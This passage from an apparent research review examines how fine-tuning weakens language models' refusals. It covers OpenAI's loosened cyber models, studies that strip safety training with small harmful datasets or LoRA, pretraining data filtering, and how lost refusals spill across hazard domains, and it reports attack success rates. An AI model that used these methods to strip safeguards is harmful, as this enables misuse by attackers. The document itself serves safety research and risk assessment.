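The company introduced its Daybreak initiative in May, according to The Hacker News (2026), and reorganized access around it in August. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol without some of the outside filters that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gives them models trained specifically for security, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber.

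OpenAI tested how often each option completed advanced requests, such as ones about bypassing a login or chaining several software flaws into one attack:

| Access | Model | What differs from ordinary access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fewer outside filters | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Earlier model with security training | 57.3% |
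| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Newer model with security training | 95.0% |

Lifting the filters raised the completion rate by half a point, so almost all of the refusals on this test came from the model itself. The further training that OpenAI used to turn GPT-5.6 Sol into GPT-5.6-Cyber raised the rate by more than 90 points. Better skills may explain part of that rise, since the training also aimed to improve them. But greater willingness was almost certainly the main cause, because Sol completed only 2.0% of requests and refusals were its known problem.

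The figures also show that the model's refusals vary within cybersecurity. OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue for code review, malware analysis and responding to break-ins, but the model that handles this work declines nearly all of the advanced requests. GPT-5.5-Cyber fell somewhere in between, and security researchers complained that it still refused too much. OpenAI may have been cautious, or the remaining refusals may have been hard to train away.

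A fourth model, GPT-6 Cyber, followed on November 5. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that it went first to a small group of approved Daybreak Red customers, and that all Red customers were due to get access over the following weeks. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* emphasizes a limit on behavior, describing a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set for it. A model can therefore refuse less on a subject and still be trained to restrict how it acts.

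Other developers are loosening restrictions for defenders. Shao reports that Anthropic's Glasswing program gives vetted users abilities that Anthropic's public models might block, and that Google offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cybersecurity guardrails. A company can loosen restrictions by changing the filters around a model, as OpenAI does for Daybreak Blue, or by training the model further. Only further training would count as domain-selective fine-tuning.

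### What OpenAI's figures leave open

OpenAI's test shows a large fall in GPT-5.6-Cyber's refusals within cybersecurity, the target area. But the company's announcements of its April, May and August models give no refusal rates for other hazard areas, such as weapons chemistry, fraud or self-harm. The May announcement lists activities that safeguards still block for trusted users, including stealing passwords and deploying malware, but these are all within cybersecurity.

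Outside testing had a similar focus. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to two government bodies that test AI models, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, so they could evaluate its cyber capabilities and safeguards. In August the company promised to publish a system card (a document reporting a model's test results) later, with further evaluations of GPT-5.6-Cyber.

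OpenAI probably preserved most of the other refusals, since a security company has no need for a model that helps with nerve agents and OpenAI would face serious criticism for selling one. But without refusal rates for the parent and the modified model in several areas, we can't tell from these releases how much the other refusals weakened. The releases are better evidence that a developer wants selective loosening, and can loosen refusals, than that the loosening was selective.

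Even if GPT-5.6-Cyber's refusals were loosened only for cybersecurity, refusals across subjects could still share a mechanism. OpenAI designed the original safety training, can measure spillover into other subjects as it appears, and can keep training until the other refusals recover. Someone fine-tuning an open-weight model on one subject may be unable or unwilling to do that. A developer's success would show that selective refusal is possible, but not whether ordinary narrow training tends to produce it.

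A tester can't tell from refusal rates why someone changed a model. For example, a tester who came across GPT-5.6-Cyber without knowing its origin would see a sharp drop in cybersecurity refusals, but that alone would not prove an attack.

In April OpenAI argued that the risk of a cybersecurity model depends on its user and level of access as well as on the model. Daybreak's controls include identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal statements from customers, and since September individual users have needed a hardware security key. These controls apply to people and accounts, so if an attacker took over an approved account, the model's refusal rates would not change.

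## The view that capability matters more than refusal

A model that has stopped refusing requests about malware or weapons chemistry adds to the danger only if its answers help someone do harm they couldn't otherwise have done. Supporters of this view think that refusals are a poor guide to this danger because they are so easy to remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that this is especially true of open-weight models. A developer that publishes a model's weights should therefore expect determined attackers to have a version that complies, whether they removed its refusals in one area or in all of them.

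One model's refusal may matter little when users can switch to another model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an analysis of open-weight releases, describes a July 2026 incident in which the AI company Hugging Face wanted to analyze material from a live cyberattack, but the commercial models it tried refused. It then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware. Hugging Face was defending itself, but attackers can switch models just as easily.

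### Willingness and ability

A model can be willing or unwilling to help in a hazard area, and able or unable to help. The combinations carry different risks:

| | Able to give serious help | Unable to give serious help |
|---|---|---|
| **Willing** | Anyone with access can get the help now | Users get answers, but poor ones |
| **Unwilling** | Refusals are holding back real help, and fine-tuning can release it | Removing the refusals adds little risk |

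Training that only removes refusals makes a model answer requests it used to refuse. How much that matters depends on what the model could already do. An attacker can also try to teach the model new skills, which is usually harder.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combined willingness and ability in one number. To measure ability, they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber threats. Its questions are generally harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. To measure willingness, they counted how often a model complied with a separate set of openly harmful requests. They then multiplied the two:

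effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is the amount by which this number rises when someone removes the model's refusals.

In the Llama 3 family, removing refusals barely changed accuracy on the biology questions. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of requests about biological weapons, while the modified models complied with up to 95%. Accuracy rose with size, from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter model.

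Suppose both models comply with 5% of requests before the change and 95% after. The small model's score rises from 0.03 to 0.52, and the large one's from 0.04 to 0.81. Before the change they look almost equally safe, although the large model has far more knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in both model families they studied and concluded that testing only the original models is misleading.

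The formula is crude. Each WMDP question has four options, so a model that answered at random would score about 25%, and if it complied with everything its "dangerous capability" would be 0.25. After adjusting for guessing, the small Llama model scores about 40% and the large one about 80%, a wider difference than in the raw scores. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that a model may be worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones, in which case the formula overstates the risk. Fine-tuning also reduced the quality of answers to harmless open-ended questions, which WMDP accuracy did not reveal. The drop was typically 10 to 30 percentage points, and was smaller in larger models.

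### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. Other developers had estimated the risks of open-weight releases by reporting how often the released model refused unsafe requests. OpenAI assumed the attacker had technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

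OpenAI trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general abilities. It also trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. It compared these with its own closed model o3 and, for biology, with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

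The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on OpenAI's test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It did about as well as o3 on average across four outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, but OpenAI had not given the others the same extra training, so their worst-case abilities were probably higher than the study showed.

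OpenAI attributes most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and the use of web browsing. On one long-form test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the approximate expert score. Removing refusals therefore changed what a user could get from the model, even in the study that best represents the capability view.

In cybersecurity, by contrast, the original gpt-oss never refused the tests, so removing refusals could not help. The extra training improved its results on professional-level hacking challenges by no more than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too early on promising approaches.

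OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded, after reviewing the tests, that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either area. On most of the biology evaluations, another open-weight model already scored the same as or close to gpt-oss. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The comparison with existing models is the weakest part of that reasoning. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) interprets the same results as a sign that open-weight models were catching up. It notes that gpt-oss came within 1.2 points of OpenAI's closed model on the laboratory-knowledge test, and that the best models were within five points of human experts. If a new model is considered acceptable whenever it is about as dangerous as the last, a long series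 of releases could add up to a large increase in risk. OpenAI made this point itself and advised developers to consider a model's absolute abilities as well as what it adds to those of existing models.

### Newer open-weight models

The finding that gpt-oss was not very dangerous applies to a model from 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that advanced open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months. In July 2025, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High capability in biology. If that estimate is right, open-weight models probably reached similar abilities during 2026.

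Government institutes have since tested newer models, particularly in cybersecurity. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests by the British and American institutes of a later Kimi model. One test measured whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a complete working attack. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* also draws on evaluations that the UK AI Security Institute published in July 2026. These indicate that leading open-weight models were trailing comparable closed models by less than before, and that some were much cheaper to use. The evidence on long, multi-step attacks came from only a handful of simulated networks, and the institute considers it weaker than the evidence from its 70 narrower tasks.

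The *Singapore Consensus* also says that developers need to analyze the harm an open-weight model could do after malicious fine-tuning, but that it is unclear how to estimate this rigorously. If testers fail to make a model dangerous, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right training. OpenAI listed several reasons why it might have underestimated what a model could do, including limited training data and simple tools.

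### Leaving hazardous material out of training

If capability matters more than refusal, developers can try to stop the model from acquiring the hazardous capability. They can filter hazardous material out of its pretraining data, so that removing its refusals later would expose much less.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained some 6.9-billion-parameter language models on unfiltered text and others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. The models trained on filtered text did much worse on the biology part of WMDP but no worse in unrelated subjects.

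The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on relevant scientific text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after initial training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models remained substantially resistant after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. In a statement published by the University of Oxford (2025), Casper said the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

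Later work suggests that claim is too strong. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing needed to reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard would now cost less than $100. That estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues had conceded that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone able to run 100 could probably run thousands. They expected good data to be harder to obtain, and noted that the WMDP material alone had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

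Maiwald and colleagues, a team led largely from the UK AI Security Institute, tested filtering the training data of models that predict features of proteins. These models don't converse, so they have no refusals, and limiting their abilities is one of the few safeguards available. The team trained versions of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data.

Filtering was selective, and it had more effect on larger models. In one test, the models predicted the effects of mutations and were scored by how well their rankings matched laboratory results. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases. However, much of the loss on viral proteins was in a single virus family, so the protection was less even than the average suggests.

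Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance, at a computing cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. Most of the relevant protein sequences are public, so data was not an obstacle. UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes filtering as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". None of the tests measured the ability to cause harm, so these figures are not estimates of the cost of making a weapon.

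How much a developer removes also matters. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic filtered text about weapons from a model's pretraining data, the model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, measured relative to chance, while it kept its useful skills. OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the training data for gpt-oss and also roughly halved several biology datasets. The halving seems to have made little difference, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model with similar general abilities whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way.

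Filtering has another gap, even without further training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when given a passage containing the answer. A model that can search the web might therefore make up for some of what it never learned. The user could run the same search, though, so the model may not add much in such cases.

### Why capability and refusal scores come apart

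Many estimates of ability in this debate rely on WMDP. A high score shows that a model has relevant knowledge, but it is easily mistaken for a sign that the model would share that knowledge when asked. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested whether models with high scores are also willing to share what they know.

They put WMDP's 3,668 questions to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in two forms. One was multiple choice, where the model had to reply with a letter. The other was an open question without the options, which they asked Llama ten times and Qwen eight times. Both models refused some of the open questions but almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even for questions that Llama had refused most of the time in open form. The models knew no less about the questions they refused, since they picked the right letter about as often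 for those as for the rest.

When Llama read open questions that it usually refused, its activations had a similarity of about 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. The similarity was below 0.04 for the same questions in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. Much of the multiple-choice format's effect came from asking for a single-letter answer. For questions that Llama usually refused in open form, adding this request to the multiple-choice version reduced the probability of a refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05.

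Epifantsev and colleagues suggest that choosing a letter competes with refusing. When they disabled the parts of Llama that contributed most to the choice, the probability of a refusal rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05, while disabling random parts had little effect. The rise is small, and they did not reproduce it in Qwen, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the behavior. Both models are also small by current standards.

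A WMDP score therefore cannot distinguish a parent model from a version with its refusals removed, as the stable accuracy in Dombrowski and colleagues' experiments also suggests. Long-form tests, by contrast, can understate a model's capability because refusals lower the score. Before OpenAI removed its refusals, gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, and treating that score as a lack of knowledge would have badly underestimated the model.

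### Where refusals still matter

The capability view is most persuasive when a model can't do much. As models improve, more of them can give serious help, and refusals block more of it. Under Dombrowski and colleagues' formula, a given rise in compliance adds more danger when accuracy is high.

The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes a closed model that was highly capable across SecureBio's biology benchmarks. With OpenAI's outside filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests on one hazardous biology task. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the task. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. An open-weight model with the same weakness would lack this protection, because whoever runs it can leave the outside filters off.

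Refusals may also prevent a good deal of casual misuse, even if they do little against an expert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove refusals, although highly motivated attackers remain a concern. OpenAI's study, which considered a well-funded attacker, was not designed to measure how much casual misuse refusals prevent.

A capability test in one area is also not a reliable guide to capability in others. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was close to o3 in biology but failed every simulated network test when it had no hints. OpenAI's study did not test fraud, harassment or self-harm, where a model may need little specialist knowledge to do damage. Almost any modern chatbot can write a plausible scam email, so for fraud, whether it refuses matters more than how capable it is.

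Filtering is unlikely to help much there. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small part of the training text, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or complying with harmful requests. Malware is probably a mixed case. A developer could filter out documents about particular attacks, but much of the skill in writing malware is ordinary programming, which customers expect a model to have.

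## Does training in one area weaken refusals in others?

The most direct test of how much training in one area weakens refusals in others gave some support to both the shared and separate views. Two small models trained to comply with cybersecurity requests kept most of their other refusals, but the same models lost refusals in almost every area when trained to comply with physical safety requests.

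### Two target areas in two small models

Mushtaq and colleagues, a team mostly at Amazon AGI, released this test in November 2025. They used a Qwen model and a Mistral model, each with 7 billion parameters, and targeted two areas, cybersecurity and "safety." The second covers physical safety, from requests about explosives to questions such as whether to step in front of a truck. For each target, they tried both unlearning, which aims to make a model lose a behavior, and ordinary fine-tuning. They then measured refusals in seven areas.

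The tables give refusal rates in percent. The average fall is in percentage points and covers the six areas outside the target. The last row gives the share of harmless prompts each model declined.

| Qwen | Parent | Cybersecurity target, unlearning | Cybersecurity target, fine-tuning | Safety target, unlearning | Safety target, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 93 | 10 | 13 | 13 | 5 |
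| Physical safety | 98 | 91 | 83 | 18 | 13 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71 | 62 |
| Bias | 100 | 95 | 94 | 62 | 35 |
| Sensitive content | 35 | 25 | 33 | 7 | 18 |
| Medical and legal | 42 | 42 | 42 | 33 | 22 |
| Privacy | 32 | 32 | 32 | 25 | 12 |
| Average fall outside target | – | 4 | 4 | 32 | 41 |
| Harmless prompts | 52 | 47 | 49 | 11 | 17 |

| Mistral | Parent | Cybersecurity target, unlearning | Cybersecurity target, fine-tuning | Safety target, unlearning | Safety target, fine-tuning |
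|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 17 |
| Physical safety | 94 | 64 | 75 | 37 | 26 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 93 |
| Bias | 97 | 95 | 91 | 40 | 45 |
| Sensitive content | 23 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 9 |
| Medical and legal | 46 | 40 | 39 | 17 | 30 |
| Privacy | 28 | 28 | 26 | 10 | 17 |
| Average fall outside target | – | 6 | 6 | 29 | 25 |
| Harmless prompts | 42 | 45 | 38 | 35 | 17 |

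When the team targeted cybersecurity, refusals in other areas fell by only four to six points on average, and most of Mistral's drop was in physical safety. When the team targeted physical safety, refusals in other areas fell by 25 to 41 points on average, and Qwen's cybersecurity refusals fell about as low as when cybersecurity was the target.

Responses to harmless prompts may help explain the difference. Qwen declined about half of them both before and after the cybersecurity training, but at most 17% after the physical safety training, which looks like the loss of a general tendency to refuse. The evidence from Mistral is weaker, since one of its two physical-safety versions still declined 35% of harmless prompts, down from 42%.

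Some of Qwen's wide loss of refusals may be due to heavier training. After lighter unlearning on physical safety, Qwen answered some questions with computer code that still amounted to a refusal, including one imitation of the message a web server sends when it denies access. The team then switched to more extensive training for that target. Mistral also lost refusals widely without that change, so heavier training can't be the whole explanation.

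Training on physical safety lowered the models' cybersecurity refusal rates by 50 to 88 points, while training on cybersecurity lowered their physical-safety refusal rates by only 7 to 30 points. The breadth of the physical-safety category may be one reason for the difference. A model trained to answer requests about many kinds of physical harm could fit its training well by learning to comply in general, whereas a model trained only on cybersecurity can fit its training by complying with a narrower range of requests. This is a guess, because Mushtaq and colleagues did not vary the breadth of a target area.

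They were able to limit the spread largely, but not fully.

### Overlap inside the model

Mushtaq and colleagues attribute the spread to similarities in how a model represents different areas. Before any refusal training, they used 200 prompts from each area to find an activation pattern that represented it. They looked at an early-middle layer because earlier research suggested that the processing that determines refusal begins there. They then measured how closely prompts from the other areas matched the patterns for cybersecurity and physical safety.

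In Mistral, the cybersecurity pattern was most similar to physical-safety prompts, while the physical-safety pattern overlapped broadly with every other area. This roughly matches where refusals decreased. Spillover between two areas could also be stronger in one direction, because one area's pattern may resemble the other's prompts more than the reverse.

But two target areas are few to base a general rule on, and toxicity doesn't fit it well. When physical safety was the target, Mistral's toxicity score fell by at most seven points, while its bias score fell by more than 50. Broad overlap with every area doesn't explain that gap. The patterns might also reflect the prompts' topics and have no role in causing refusals. A stronger test would be to measure the overlap for a third area, such as privacy, use it to predict which refusals will fall, and only then train the model.

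The account does agree with Li and colleagues' finding that, for harmful advice, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. If closeness drives the spread, refusals in neighboring areas weaken together while those in distant areas mostly survive, so the first two views are both partly right.

### From general harm to malicious code

In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a cross-domain experiment as groundwork for a defense called SAFEHOLD. They trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, two on harmful material about code and one on general harmful material, using the same amount of data and the same training procedure. They then tested each version on three sets of malicious-code requests, with between 178 and 215 tasks per set.

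All three kinds of training weakened the model's refusals, and the general material weakened them most on every test. General training raised the attack success rate from the parent model's 8% to 98% on one test, from 31% to 92% on another, and from 26% to 97% on the third. Tian and colleagues conclude that the subject of the training data does not reliably predict how severe the damage will be or how far it will extend.

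That conclusion is reasonable for a provider deciding which customers' data to worry about, but it is less useful for explaining why the loss of refusals spreads between areas. The three datasets differ in more than subject, and the general one may have been more effective at teaching compliance. It may also have included requests about hacking, since keeping the test requests out of the training data, as the team did, does not keep out the whole subject.

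The experiment also can't show whether the versions trained on code had lost refusals on fraud, self-harm or weapons chemistry, because all three tests were about code. For domain-selective fine-tuning, that is the most important question. The results do show that training on general harm can weaken refusals of malicious-code requests, much as training on physical safety weakened cybersecurity refusals in the work by Mushtaq and colleagues.

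In an early study, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed refusals across seven categories of misuse. The original model refused 95% of 783 questions in these categories, and the modified model refused five of them. The training data did not cover copyright, but the study's overall figures imply that the modified model refused only about 12 of 103 copyright questions. Because the training was broad, this is better evidence that removing refusals in many areas also weakens them in an omitted area than that removing them in one area weakens them in others.

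To find out what harmful training damages, Tian and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless cybersecurity requests using only a model's internal activations. In three models, the classifiers worked about as well after harmful training as before, scoring above 0.97 in the later layers (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet on one test, these models gave harmful answers to at least 97% of malicious-code requests.

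The model still contained the information that a request was harmful, but it rarely led to a refusal. If all areas rely on the same link between that information and refusing, damage to the link would reduce refusals in all of them. The team trained new classifiers for each version of a model, so the classifiers can't confirm this. They show that the information is still available, but not that the original safety mechanism is intact.

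Across the five models that Tian and colleagues trained on general harmful material, the average attack success rate was 95%, yet the models declined an average of 59% of harmless prompts, up from 4% before the training. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training simply weakens a single refusal mechanism. By contrast, Mushtaq and colleagues' physical-safety models declined fewer harmless prompts than their parent models.

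### Uneven losses after other kinds of training

Refusals can weaken unevenly even when training has no harmful aim. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, May 2026) covers guard models, which screen requests for another AI system. One of them, WildGuard, is built on Mistral 7B. After it was trained on harmless general instructions, the overall success rate of attacks on it rose from 9.2% to 17.1%.

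The change varied by category. Attack success rose from 10% to 40% for malware and hacking, from 10% to 30% for sexual and adult content, and from 0% to 6% for chemical and biological requests. For fraud it fell from 10% to 0%. Hossain and colleagues write that the training made 14 of 22 categories worse, but in their table attack success rose in 11, fell in two and stayed the same in nine.

They suggest that the losses were smaller where the original model was safest, because training does more damage where a model is already close to letting harmful requests through. The table supports this only in part, since attack success for hate and harassment rose from 0% to 19%.

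Some of the unevenness is surely noise. "Malware and hacking" worsened by 30 points, while "cybercrime and intrusion", which overlaps heavily with it, did not change. Judging from the percentages, the first category probably had 10 prompts and the second 16, so the 30-point change would have come from three prompts.

*Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) gives some of the few separate figures for chemistry. It compares training on several subjects, including engineering, law and cybersecurity, with training on two openly harmful datasets, and measures how often several automated attacks succeed. Training on the cybersecurity dataset slightly raised attack success for cybercrime but did not raise it for chemistry in either of the two attacks with complete figures.

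One of the two harmful datasets raised attack success in chemistry from 8–17%, depending on the attack, to 42–58%. The other greatly raised attack success for manipulation and general crime, but in chemistry it had no effect under two attacks and raised success slightly under a third. Whether harmful training weakens refusals in chemistry may therefore depend on the dataset, much as in Tian and colleagues' comparison. But the percentages imply that the test used only 12 chemistry prompts.

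Results in the copyright category hardly changed in most of these comparisons, unlike in the Llama 2 study. A model may fail to reproduce a copyrighted text because it hasn't memorized it, and removing refusals won't change that.

### When a model learns to refuse in one area

If refusals share a mechanism, teaching a model to refuse in one area should also make it refuse in others. In June 2026, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, using a version of Mistral 7B that had been trained to be helpful but had no safety training. This model gave harmful answers to 92% of 240 test requests.

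They gave some copies safety training on harassment alone, others on illegal acts alone, and others on a broad mix. Each kind of training came in four versions, based on different ethical principles. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over the four versions.

| Area tested | Before safety training | Trained on harassment | Trained on illegal acts | Trained on a broad mix |
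|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 98 | 39 | 9 | 10 |
| Cybercrime | 89 | 32 | 15 | 12 |
| Harassment | 86 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| General harm | 96 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Illegal acts | 93 | 16 | 10 | 7 |
| Misinformation | 91 | 27 | 20 | 9 |
| All requests | 92 | 25 | 13 | 9 |

Safety training on one area carried over strongly to the others, but not completely. The effect is clearest in two cases where Del Pinal and colleagues removed every example of the tested area from the training data. Training on harassment still cut harmful answers to chemical and biological requests from 98% to 39%, and training on illegal acts cut harmful answers to misinformation requests from 91% to 20%.

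The carry-over also seems to depend on how similar the two areas are. Models trained on harassment remained worst at chemical and biological requests, which have little in common with harassment. Training on illegal acts worked about as well for those requests as training on the broad mix, but the team had not removed chemical and biological examples from the illegal-acts data, so this result is weaker evidence of carry-over.

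Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, found a similar pattern when they strengthened refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, which already had safety training. Strengthening refusals in any one of five categories raised refusals in the other four. For example, the Llama version trained to refuse requests about crime also refused 90% of a small set of health questions, up from 50%. Its refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 1.2% to 2.6%, so it had not just started refusing everything.

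They also identified the 20% of components in part of the Llama model that mattered most for refusing in each category. They measured the overlap between two categories as the number of components in both sets divided by the number in either. The average was 0.57. If the sets had been random, we would expect:

overlap = (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.04 / 0.36 ≈ 0.11

This is consistent with pruning results from Orgad and colleagues, in which disabling parameters tied to one kind of harm also reduced harmful answers of other kinds. But Kasliwal and colleagues drew refusal phrases from the same set for every category, which probably increased the overlap. Some of the shared components may affect how the model words a refusal but not whether it refuses.

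Learning to refuse also differs from learning to stop refusing. A model with no safety training probably has some general notion of harm from its original training text, and training on a few hundred refusals may be enough to connect that notion to its behavior. A safety-trained model already has that connection and may only need to learn an exception for one area. So these two studies support a shared basis for refusals, but they don't show how much removing refusals in one area would weaken refusals in others.

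### How much the tests can support

All the models that researchers trained to comply with requests in a single area had about 7 billion parameters. Mushtaq and colleagues say they lacked the computing resources to test larger ones, and the July 2026 version of their paper covers the same two models and two target areas. The Llama 2 model had 70 billion parameters, but its training covered many areas at once. A larger model might separate subjects more finely, which would reduce spillover, or it might represent harm as a more unified concept, which would increase spillover. Qwen and Mistral produced different results at the same size and with the same target, so size isn't the only factor.

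Closeness to the training target is the most promising explanation for which other areas' refusals weaken, but researchers have rarely tested it separately from the target's breadth. Physical safety is both very broad and close to many other areas, and "general harmful material" is broader still. Cybersecurity, the narrowest target with a full set of measurements, produced the least spillover. Testing a narrow target that is close to many other areas would help distinguish the two explanations.

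Small tests limit what we can conclude about small spillovers. Mushtaq and colleagues' figures suggest about 100 physical-safety prompts in the cybersecurity experiment, so Qwen's fall from 98% to 91% came from about seven prompts. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a rough 95% margin of error:

1.96 × √(0.98 × 0.02 / 100 + 0.91 × 0.09 / 100) ≈ 0.06

The real fall could therefore be between about 1 and 13 points. The same calculation for Mistral's 30-point fall gives a range of about 20 to 40 points. Training on cybersecurity almost certainly spilled over into physical safety in Mistral, but the spillover in Qwen's unlearned version could have been trivial.

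A small drop in percentage points can also be a large relative loss if the starting refusal rate is low. Unlearning physical safety lowered Mistral's privacy refusal rate by only 18 percentage points, but that was about two-thirds of the original rate.

The judges also measured different things. Mushtaq and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to score the replies, counting a harmless answer to a harmful request as a refusal. For toxicity and bias, it instead judged whether the reply was toxic or biased. The bias test used questions about religious people that could not be answered from the given facts, such as which of two people had committed a crime, and the right reply was that the answer was unclear. When Mistral's score fell from 97% to 40%, the model was mostly guessing where it should have said it didn't know. This is harmful, but it resembles the emergent misalignment discussed earlier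 more than a lost refusal.

The clearest evidence of spillover in refusals is therefore that cybersecurity refusals collapsed after training on physical safety, in both models and under both kinds of training.

In the malicious-code tests, Tian and colleagues counted a reply as a successful attack if it engaged with the request, even if the harm wasn't clearly severe. A stricter judge might have found lower attack success rates, although a manual check of half the replies agreed with the judge every time. Refusal rates alone can also mislead, because a model that stops refusing may still not comply. After harmless training, the guard model Granite Guardian's refusal rate on 20 harmful prompts fell from 85% to 0%, but Hossain and colleagues found that it complied with none of them because all its replies were incoherent or off topic.

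### Untested pairs of areas

Spillover can differ by direction, so seven areas make 42 ordered pairs of a target and another area. Mushtaq and colleagues measured 12 of them, six targeting cybersecurity and six targeting physical safety. They did not target privacy, bias, toxicity, sensitive content, or medical and legal advice. They also didn't score fraud or chemical and biological weapons separately, so the results could hide a large change in either within a wider category or miss it entirely.

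The missing pairs include those that matter most for misuse. None of these studies removed refusals in weapons chemistry alone and then measured refusals in malware or fraud. None trained a model to answer malware requests and then measured its weapons chemistry refusals with a reasonably large test. The closest result comes from Hadetskyi and colleagues, who edited a much larger model without training it. On one test, its cybercrime refusals fell by 37 points and its chemical and biological refusals by 12.

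Fraud and malware are another important gap. Both involve phishing, stolen passwords and identity theft, so they are a good pair for testing the prediction that refusals weaken most in neighboring areas. A simple check would be to train one model on malware and test it on fraud and self-harm, as long as requests that belong to both malware and fraud were handled separately.

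## How much data is needed

Each experiment on spillover used a roughly fixed amount of training data, so none shows how the amount affects the results. Other studies have varied the amount, but it is easy to confuse three figures: how much data it takes to weaken refusals at all, to keep the weakening within one area, and to add skills or knowledge the model lacks. Published amounts range from one prompt for weakening refusals to tens of millions of tokens for adding knowledge. There is hardly any evidence on how much data it takes to keep the effect within one area.

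### Weakening refusals at all

In October 2023, two teams showed that training on a small number of harmful examples could undo most of a model's safety training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 10, 50 or 100 examples. They gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories, and counted the answers that GPT-4 gave the highest of five harm scores. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on up to 2,000 examples and counted its harmful answers to 200 requests, partly by hand. The table shows the percentage of requests that got harmful answers.

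| Harmful training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 2, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
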